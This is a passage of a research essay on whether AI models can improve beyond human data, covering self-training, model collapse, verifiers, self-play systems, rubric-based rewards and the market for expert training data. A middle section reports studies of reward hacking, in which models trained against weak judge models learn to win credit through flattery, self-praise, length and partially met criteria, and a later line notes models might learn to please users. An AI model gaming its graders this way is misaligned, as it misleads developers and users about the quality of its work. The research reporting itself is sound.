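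In self-training, each model produces the data for its successor, so the successor can contain at most as much knowledge as the model before it. Li and colleagues saw something like this when they repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts. The judge had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and grade replies accordingly. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected almost everything, even though its criticisms looked reasonable in any single round.

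However, the inequality limits only a model's information, not its score. For example, training a model on its own most common answers can raise its score on single attempts in the same way as voting, without outside help. Self-training can therefore improve a model for a while by making better use of the information it already has.

### What a verifier adds

The limit changes if an outside signal S, such as whether a program passed its tests, helps decide what the model learns from:

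I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model) + I(X; S | current model)

The last term is the information the signal provides about the task beyond what the model already knows. Suppose a model has narrowed a problem down to eight equally likely answers, so it lacks three bits. A verifier can supply the missing information by checking the model's candidates one at a time until it finds the right answer. The first check gives 0.54 bits on average.

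Li and colleagues argue that the signal has to stay independent of the model. If the verifier drifts along with the model it scores, its scores gradually stop providing new information. Even with a good verifier, the inequality allows improvement but doesn't guarantee it.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) similarly argue that a model learning only to reproduce its predecessor's output has no standard for telling a better successor from one that is merely different. But they don't conclude that people have to stay involved. An AI scientist could run experiments and read instruments with little human help, and the results could still prove it wrong.

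### Information for a learner with limited computation

A proof checker doesn't fit this account easily. The axioms already determine which proofs it will accept, so a learner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing new from its verdicts. By the same reasoning, AlphaZero learned almost nothing from playing chess against itself, since a short program contains both the rules and the learning method.

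Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take this as a sign that the standard measures leave something out. They propose a measure for learners with limited computing time. Among all the models that can run within the time limit, find the one with the smallest total of

length of the model + length of the data when encoded with the model

They call the length of that model the data's epiplexity. It measures the structure the learner can extract, while the length of the encoded data measures what still looks random. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. The area is small if the model learns everything right away or never learns anything, and large if it keeps improving for a long time.

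They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, that change at each step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. They ran each rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting row. The models learned rule 15 almost immediately because it produces simple repeating patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from random. The models kept improving on rule 54 during training, and its data had high epiplexity.

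All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation can turn a few lines of rules into either data worth learning from or noise. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is useful. A model could learn a great deal about rule 54 without getting better at anything people want it to do.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known evidence against training on generated data. It describes "model collapse", in which each generation of models learns from the previous one's output and the results gradually resemble the original data less and less. Rare things disappear first. If a phrase appears in 1 in 1,000 documents, a sample of 1,000 documents will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample would never produce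 the phrase, so no later generation could recover it.

Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote continuations of the training passages, which became the training data for the next generation. With none of the original text kept, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers generated text with beam search, which favours likely continuations and so leaves out unusual ones.

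Developers usually keep their old data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) distinguishes between replacing data and accumulating it. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the human share drops to zero after one generation. If the output is added to the earlier data, the human share still falls towards zero, but the model's error probably doesn't grow without limit. Some of these results assume that the amount of generated data grows no faster than linearly.

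A formula from Zenil and colleagues shows how a shrinking share of outside data can be enough. If a share α of each round's data is accurate and comes from outside, the round multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − α. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/100, the error left after 99 rounds is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100 = 1/100

Yet only 1% of the data in the last round came from outside. If that outside share halves every round instead, about 29% of the original error never goes away. The formula ignores errors from finite samples, which cause rare phrases to be lost.

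A model can keep its error within limits without improving. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model's generalisation from improving. Large pretraining experiments don't show this happening in general. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. The training data included web text that a 7-billion-parameter model had rephrased and textbook-style material it had written from scratch.

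In one study, models given large amounts of data reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text than when trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. Mixtures containing textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. The study covered only one round of generation, and the model that generated the text was larger than any model trained on it.

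*It's All Training* (2026) goes further by using only synthetic text. The researchers generated almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on this text and two identical models on human-written text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. The model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the other two had extra training on conversations and test questions.

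The result shows that a small amount of good human text can teach a model a lot, but the model didn't make this data itself. People wrote the articles, and the models that generated the questions and answers had learned to do this from a frontier model. The trained models also did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge that the articles didn't cover. *Continually self-improving AI*, a 2026 thesis, describes a method in which a model writes more pretraining text for itself without a stronger teacher.

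An average score can also hide damage to particular skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data made its strong mathematical skills stronger and its weak ones weaker. This resembles the loss of rare phrases, because a model seldom produces good examples of what it does badly.

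### Filtering generated data

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that filtering the data with a good verifier can prevent it. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. In each round, they kept only the 10% that another network rated most realistic.

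The researchers measured quality by FID, a score for how closely generated images match real ones, where lower is better. The generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, its images got much worse. But the verifier, the network that judged the images, had learned from 60,000 real ones, so human data still reached the generator through it. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

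Yi and colleagues also prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering eventually moves the learner's estimate to the verifier's. Suppose the true value is 2.0, the verifier's judgements centre on 2.1 and the learner starts at 2.6. Filtering will improve the learner's estimate at first, but it will settle at 2.1 rather than 2.0. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the final estimate.

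A test on news summaries showed a similar pattern. When the researchers kept only the summaries closest to human-written ones, a language model with 135 million parameters improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, it didn't improve.

### Geometry without human proofs

Self-made data has had some of its best results in mathematics, where a verifier can be almost perfectly reliable. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that learned from theorems and proofs it had generated itself.

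A program made nearly a billion random geometric figures by combining standard constructions such as midpoints and centres of triangles. For each figure, a symbolic engine applied rules of geometry and algebra until it could deduce nothing more. The program then worked backwards from each deduced statement to find the steps and the parts of the figure needed to prove it.

Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the theorem. To prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, for example, it helps to add the midpoint of the base. Choosing which points to add is the hardest part of many geometry proofs, because there are infinitely many possibilities. The program moved these extra points out of the theorem's premises and into its proof, so that a model trained on the data would learn to add them.

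This produced more than 100 million different theorems with proofs, of which about 9 million involved extra points. The researchers trained a language model from scratch on these theorems and proofs, without any human text. To solve a problem, the engine deduces everything it can. If that isn't enough, the language model suggests a point to add and the engine tries again.

The table gives results on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

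| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-designed rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry trained on 20% of the data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

With a model trained on generated proofs, AlphaGeometry's engine solved 11 more of the 30 olympiad problems than it did alone, compared with 4 more when human-designed rules were used instead. None of the 30 problems appeared in the training data. AlphaGeometry didn't need human proofs, but it still relied on human knowledge of geometry. People wrote the engine's rules, chose the constructions and translated the problems into the system's language, which can't express about a quarter of the contest's geometry problems.

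### AlphaProof

Most of mathematics has no engine that can deduce theorems so easily. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which works in Lean, the proof-checking language that Polu and colleagues used. A language model translated human-written problems into millions of formal statements. AlphaProof then learned by trying to prove or disprove them, and Lean checked its attempts. A mistranslated problem can still be useful, because Lean can check a proof of the resulting formal statement even if it differs from the original problem.

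For the 2024 olympiad, people translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry handled the geometry. Together they scored at silver-medal level, though they took days rather than the hours contestants get. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on them before solving the originals.

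AlphaProof started with human proofs, then found the rest of its training proofs itself. With more computing power it could find more, but it still relied on people for the original problems.

### Models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) removes the human-written problems as well, by having one language model both propose programming tasks and solve them. In each task, the model has to predict a short program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples.

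A computer runs each program the model proposes to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same result. Running the program also supplies the correct answer. The model then attempts the task several times and gets a reward for each correct solution. For proposing a task, it gets 1 minus its average success rate, or 0 if it never succeeds. A task it solves on one attempt in eight gives a reward of 0.875, while one it always solves gives 0. This encourages the model to propose tasks that are hard but not impossible.

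After this training, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder improved on human-written programming and mathematics tests. The average gain was 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion. The "zero" refers only to the training tasks, as all the models had already been pretrained on human text and code. The larger models, which generally start out more capable, gained more from the same method.

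R-Zero, a 2025 system from Tencent and several universities, makes two copies of a base model, one to set mathematics problems and one to solve them. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct rather than checking answers with a program. The problem-setter gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's attempts give that answer. This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by about 6.5 points.

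However, as the problems got harder over three rounds, the accuracy of the solver's most common answer fell from 79% to 63%. By Li and colleagues' criterion, R-Zero has no outside signal, so it can only make better use of the base model's existing knowledge. Absolute Zero does have one, because running a program can show that an answer is wrong even when all the model's attempts agree.

### How much each attempt can teach

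A verifier adds information, but a pass-or-fail reward adds very little at a time. If a model succeeds with probability p, the reward carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt. This is highest at p = 50%, which is where R-Zero's problem-setter aims.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

A model can learn from every token of a demonstration. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model can gain at most 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits per token for most of it. At 3 bits per token, a 10,000-token demonstration would provide 30,000 bits, while a model's own attempt of the same length, given only a pass-or-fail mark at the end, provides at most 1 bit.

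Ord checks the estimate against GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens of training data. At 32 bits per parameter, GPT-4 would have roughly 3 bits of storage per token. But *It's All Training* cites a study that estimated that models like these can memorise only about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could retain about 0.4 bits per token. A 10,000-token demonstration would still carry thousands of times as much information as a single reward.

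Counting bits overstates the value of demonstrations, because many of the bits concern wording. Li and colleagues point out that if a problem has many equally good answers, imitation also teaches the model which one the writer chose. With 1,024 such answers, identifying the chosen one takes 10 bits, none of which help the model solve the problem. A pass-or-fail reward indicates only whether the answer is right.

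R1-Zero shows how much a small number of relevant bits can do. Its 5.3 million attempts can have given it at most 5.3 million bits (about 670 kilobytes) about which answers were correct. By Ord's estimate, its base model could have taken in several million times as much from pretraining. Yet the rewards were enough to produce its large improvement on the AIME. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly found that a 151-kilobyte program can be enough to adapt a pretrained model to some tasks. So few bits couldn't teach a model mathematics from nothing, which suggests why the method depends so heavily on the base model.

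Cost is still a problem. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to find that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when answering. He expects such increases in training to become impractical soon, so that further gains will depend mostly on longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive.

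Low information per attempt can explain diminishing returns in reinforcement learning only if learning also becomes less efficient as training goes on. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining to learn the same amount, it would start further behind, but each tenfold increase in computation could still bring the same improvement. Efficiency could fall when attempts get longer, since the model then uses more computation for each score it receives.

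In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the research organisation Epoch AI responds to Ord's broader conclusion, accepting that harder tasks often take more steps but arguing that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Self-made data can also carry more than one bit of information per attempt. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned from its search's probabilities for every move as well as from who won.

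### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text for training, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can usefully repeat it. They expect language models to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue, or earlier if developers train models on far more text than is efficient for their size.

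DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about 11% of that amount. A little over three more doublings would use up the rest. The existing text would still be useful, but developers could no longer improve models simply by adding more.

Synthetic text eases this limit but doesn't remove it. If a third of a training set is rephrased text, as in the best mixtures Kang and colleagues tested, a 300-trillion-token stock of original text is enough for a training set of 450 trillion tokens. The larger benefit is that models can reach the same loss with much less training. Both benefits depend on good original text, and Kang and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared when rephrased text replaced all the web text.

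In formal mathematics, the amount of human text matters much less. AlphaGeometry used none, and a system with a proof checker can keep producing correct proofs as long as it has computing power and suitable problems. Programming is similar where tests are reliable. But most facts about the world don't follow from axioms. A model can't work out who won last week's election from older text, however long it computes, so someone has to report the result.

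## What happens where success cannot be checked automatically

A proof checker can score any number of attempts at a theorem, but no program can decide whether a legal brief is persuasive, a short story is moving or a manager handled a dispute well. Reinforcement learning in these fields therefore needs another source of scores. Developers have tried models trained on people's preferences, rubrics that a model applies, and practice environments that engineers build by hand.

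### Why law and management resist the loop

Good work in these fields has several qualities at once. A medical answer, for example, should be correct, complete, relevant and safe. Two good answers may share hardly a sentence, so an answer-matching program like Olmo's can't grade them.

Some of this work eventually has a clear result. A court case has a winner, and a business makes a profit or a loss. But the result may take years to arrive, and it depends on much besides the decision the model is learning to make. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a model must be able to try it many times from the same starting point. A thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but a law firm can't file the same case 16 times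 with different briefs to see which ones win. It therefore can't make the comparison between attempts that GRPO relies on.

Patel's main example is computer use. It's easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, yet he thinks models have improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding. He attributes this partly to the difficulty of practising, since Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents making the same purchase. He also mentions other possible causes, such as a shortage of good visual data in pretraining, so the slow progress doesn't by itself prove his point.

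### Learning what people prefer

The oldest of the three substitutes is a preference model, like the one OpenAI trained on its contractors' rankings. It gives each answer a score r such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people can be expected to prefer A about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, that rises to about 88%. Once the scoring model is trained, the developer can use its scores as rewards for millions of new answers without asking people to judge them.

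A preference model learns whatever predicts people's choices, which may not be what makes an answer good. If longer answers usually contain more useful information, for example, the preference model can learn to reward length, and RL will then produce long answers whether or not they are useful. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that preference models tend to pick up on length, formatting and the rankers' biases, and that they need many comparisons. R1's developers limited their use of preference rewards for a similar reason.

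### Scoring answers with a rubric

A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria for one particular question. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a serious mistake, which they called pitfalls, got 0.9. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The table applies these weights to three invented answers.

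| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Score** | 2.9 in total | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

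If these answers made up a whole group in GRPO, their mean score would be about 0.75, so training would make A more likely and B and C less likely. A model can therefore learn from a group with no perfect answer, which it can't do when every imperfect answer scores 0. But C scores higher than B even though it tells the patient to stop an important medicine. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle, and got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

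Researchers tested several kinds of reward on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, with an overall score from the judge | 23.9% |
| RL, with a score for how the answer compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
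| RL, with model-written rubrics and no reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL, with human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL, with model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitation did worst, so the expert answers were much more useful as a basis for grading than as examples to copy. This favours the starting-point view in a field without an automatic verifier. Experts still mattered, because the model-written rubrics were worth about 4 points more when the model writing them could see a reference answer, and because physicians had decided what counted as a good answer in the test.

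Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining answer checking for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes a study that used rubrics to penalise bad mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have missed.

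A weakness of the HealthBench scores is that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge both during training and in the main tests. If the trained models had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, the tests could have counted that as improvement.

### How models exploit the grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used the same judge and found that models do exploit it. They trained a similar Qwen model on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, in others. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models from different companies marked the answers again. The researchers then counted how many of the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit were rejected by all three panel models.

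With the weak grader, the panel rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria at the start of training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. The weak grader's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

A grader's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of this. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria when grading the starting model's answers, and wrongly gave credit on about 10%. Training then made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned credit, including those credited by mistake, so the grading errors became much more common.

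In just over a third of the mistakes, the grader gave credit for an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In others, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the one the criterion asked for. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

A better grader can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same judges preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1 point for completeness but lost almost 3 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

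Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. An answer about warfarin could meet all four criteria in the table, add three paragraphs of invented facts and still get full marks. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant thing it might add.

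The researchers ran each configuration only once, and their panel consists of models, which could miss some of the same errors as the grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids the second problem by using a task with exact answers, though one far from medicine. Its 4-billion-parameter models had to explain the decisions of policy rules written as code. They trained with deliberately damaged graders while an exact checker scored every attempt. Compared with training on exact rewards, training with an overly lenient grader lowered the true score in every repeat of the experiment, and a second lenient grader lowered it more.

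Some of the ways models exploit a judge model to get higher scores are familiar from human life. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length.

Developers may at least be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at around the time that the panel's scores peaked, while the grader's own scores gave no reason to stop. Measuring the gap requires no outside judge, but it doesn't show what the rubric is missing.

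### Building places to practise

Another approach is to turn part of a job into something a program can check. Engineers build a copy of an application such as Gmail or Slack and fill it with invented messages. They write a task, such as moving a meeting to a time when everyone is free, and a program that checks the calendar afterwards. The model can then attempt the task thousands of times, starting from a fresh copy each time.

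Building the checks is slow work. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes it as routine software engineering, much of which labs pay other companies to do. The checks are also easy to get wrong, as Yao and colleagues found when they had to discard most of a public collection of tasks for terminal agents.

An environment covers only the part of the job that its builders can simulate. A program can check that a contract is in the right folder and contains a termination clause, but not whether the clause will protect the client in a dispute three years later. Patel doubts that anyone could build an environment for winning elections or starting a rocket company, because the useful information appears only when someone tries to do these things in the real world.

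### Does practice on mathematics and code carry over?

These substitutes would matter less if RL on checkable tasks also made models better at everything else. Patel describes such transfer as the laboratories' main bet and an open empirical question. Studies from mid-2025 found that RL in one field often helps in similar fields but much less in others.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares models trained with RL only on mathematics, code or both. On average, they improved by 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on coding, but their results on knowledge-intensive tasks barely changed (−0.27%). RL on knowledge-intensive reasoning, by contrast, did help with mathematics and code. If that result holds more widely, developers have a reason to collect tasks from fields such as law and medicine even if they mainly want models that are better at mathematics.

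Transfer isn't reliable even between fields where a program can check the answers. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), RL on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. RL on code improved performance on most other tasks when the model could already follow instructions. A base model given the same training picked up the rigid format of the code examples, which made it harder to extract its answers to other questions. Some apparent failures of transfer may therefore be formatting problems.

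What the model learned in pretraining also seems to matter. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that RL on other fields improved performance in mathematics, code and science, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly with RL on those fields themselves. It suggests that models already know a lot about the first group from pretraining, and that RL on almost anything can bring this knowledge out. That fits Ni and colleagues' finding that RL helps most on tasks that pretraining has prepared the model for. Training on a simple mixture of tasks from all six fields improved reasoning in general, with little interference between them, but someone has to supply the tasks for each field.

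In one recent test, RL on open-ended tasks did not damage a model's other skills. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) compares a model before and after this training. The model's scores on code editing, instruction following, long documents and mathematics held steady or, in several cases, rose.

These studies mostly use tests with right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether RL on mathematics would help a model write a better brief or give a colleague better advice. Testing that properly would require people who can judge the work.

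### What laboratories buy from experts

Companies that recruit experts as contractors do much of the work of writing tasks, rubrics and example answers. The best-documented is Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt.

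Gross revenue is what customers pay Mercor. About two-thirds of it goes to contractors, 茄子 (2026) writes in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a summary of The Information's reporting for the Chinese site Zhidongxi. That would be roughly $410 million for the half-year, leaving Mercor about $200 million before its other costs. Its gross margin, the share left after the direct cost of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

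Larger figures in circulation are annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue is multiplied by twelve. Mercor reached $2 billion by that measure in June, and the research company Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion at the end of October. These figures show how fast the business is growing but overstate what customers have paid so far.

Mercor's growth may also overstate the growth of the market, because some of its new business may be work that Scale AI would otherwise have done. Scale AI, once one of the laboratories' largest suppliers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, before Meta absorbed most of the company.

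The spending covers several kinds of work, only some of which could supply demonstrations. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes experts who complete example tasks, explain their reasoning and write rubrics. Job listings he cites are for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and management consultants to write model market research. This work could supply demonstrations for a model to copy or reference answers for grading. Other experts write the problems, and Mercor's contractors also assess models' answers.

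No supplier or laboratory appears to have published how it divides its spending among demonstrations, problems and grading, or how that split has changed. The visible signs suggest a move towards problems and grading. For example, in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs practice environments. But the growth in total spending doesn't show whether demonstrations are becoming more or less important.

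Laboratories have also tried to get demonstrations by recording ordinary work. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train models. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*, which relays a Reuters report, quotes a spokesman as saying that models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers. It also mentions a January report that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs.

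Mark Zuckerberg reportedly gave a broader reason at a company meeting, saying that models learn by watching really smart people (XYZ, *Meta wycofała się ze śledzenia pracowników. W ten sposób chciała trenować AI*, citing the Guardian). Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and that Meta suspended it after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the recordings. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the data. The episode shows that a leading developer still wanted demonstrations of everyday work in 2026, but it doesn't show how much they would have helped.

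### Lasting dependence or a passing cost

Patel takes the spending as a sign that models learn very inefficiently. He estimates that teaching a model each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. He also estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, about 165,000 times as many.

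*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in teaching them web browsers and spreadsheets one by one. If they won't, then human-level AI isn't close. The essay argues that the laboratories' spending on this training shows they don't expect models to learn on the job soon.

One reply is that teaching a common skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every user's copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but says most jobs depend on details that no shared training run can cover. He gives the example of a biologist who has to tell whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do this, but another laboratory may prepare its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks like it.

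The dilemma leaves out a third possibility. A company might expect models to learn on the job in three years and still pay to teach them spreadsheets now, because it can sell that skill in the meantime. Its spending would then show only that models can't yet learn on the job.

Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), makes the stronger claim in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He made the claim while announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, so he had an obvious interest in it.

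Models are already taking over parts of the work, which supports the view that the cost of human data is temporary. In the HealthBench experiment, model-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as human-written ones. DeepSeek-V4 judges its own attempts with little human annotation, and Patel himself expects models to build accurate copies of applications once they are good enough at coding. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

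Mercor's forecasts to investors are also hard to reconcile with endless demand for human work. The company expects its gross margin to reach 46% next year and 56% in 2030. If contractors remain its main direct cost, their share of revenue would fall from about two-thirds to less than half by 2030. Mercor could achieve this by charging more or selling more software, but it evidently doesn't expect payments to experts to grow as fast as its revenue.

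Grading is probably the hardest part to hand over to a model. A model that writes its own rubrics and grades its own answers can reward its own mistakes, and the experiments with weak graders show that models quickly learn to exploit them in training. A self-play system for mathematics can avoid this by using a proof checker, but one for law would still need some outside evidence of what good work is.

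Ordinary users might supply that evidence. Patel imagines a model at the end of 2027 that works with someone for a week, gets a thumbs up or down, and keeps what it learned if the person was satisfied. Laboratories would then need fewer paid experts, though people would still grade the work. The model might also learn to please users instead of helping them, as can happen when training uses a preference model.

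Total spending doesn't show which reading is right, because it depends on how many skills developers try to teach as well as how much each one costs. If models needed half as many expert hours per skill but developers taught them four times as many skills, spending would double even though models depended less on experts for each skill. A better measure would be how many expert hours each new generation of models needs to reach the same standard in a field it hasn't trained on. Neither the laboratories nor their suppliers appear to publish this figure.

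## Have models gone beyond what people already knew?

By December 2026, AI systems had produced proofs for several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But going beyond human knowledge can mean several things, and some of them are compatible with the view that human demonstrations set a lasting limit.

A model can outperform individual people, as the chess models trained on weaker players' games did. This is consistent with the bound view, because a model can do so by averaging out people's mistakes or combining what different people know.

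A model can also produce a result that no one had, though some new results are trivial. A calculator that multiplies two random 50-digit numbers almost certainly gives an answer nobody has written down. A proof of a famous open problem is far more impressive and shows that a model can do more than repeat its training data. But the more careful supporters of the bound view talk about effective support, meaning the outputs a model is already fairly likely to produce, and a new proof may fall within it as a combination of familiar steps.

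If a model acquired an ability that was absent from its training data, that would be direct evidence against the bound view. To confirm this, researchers would need to know what was in the data, or at least show that the base model couldn't find the solution in a very large number of attempts.

### AlphaEvolve's constructions

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, finds mathematical objects with unusually good properties, such as an arrangement of shapes that wastes little space. The user supplies a program that scores candidates. A language model rewrites some of the best programs so far, the scorer runs the new versions, and the best go into the next round. These programs usually search for the object rather than describe it directly, and each has a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

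Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them, improved on it for several and fell short on others. For one problem, it found a general construction. Another Google system proved the construction correct, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The researchers say that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods.

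The language model's weights don't change during this process. The model doesn't have to write a record-breaking solution in one attempt, because the scorer keeps each small improvement. A system can therefore reach solutions that the model inside it would almost never produce in a single attempt.

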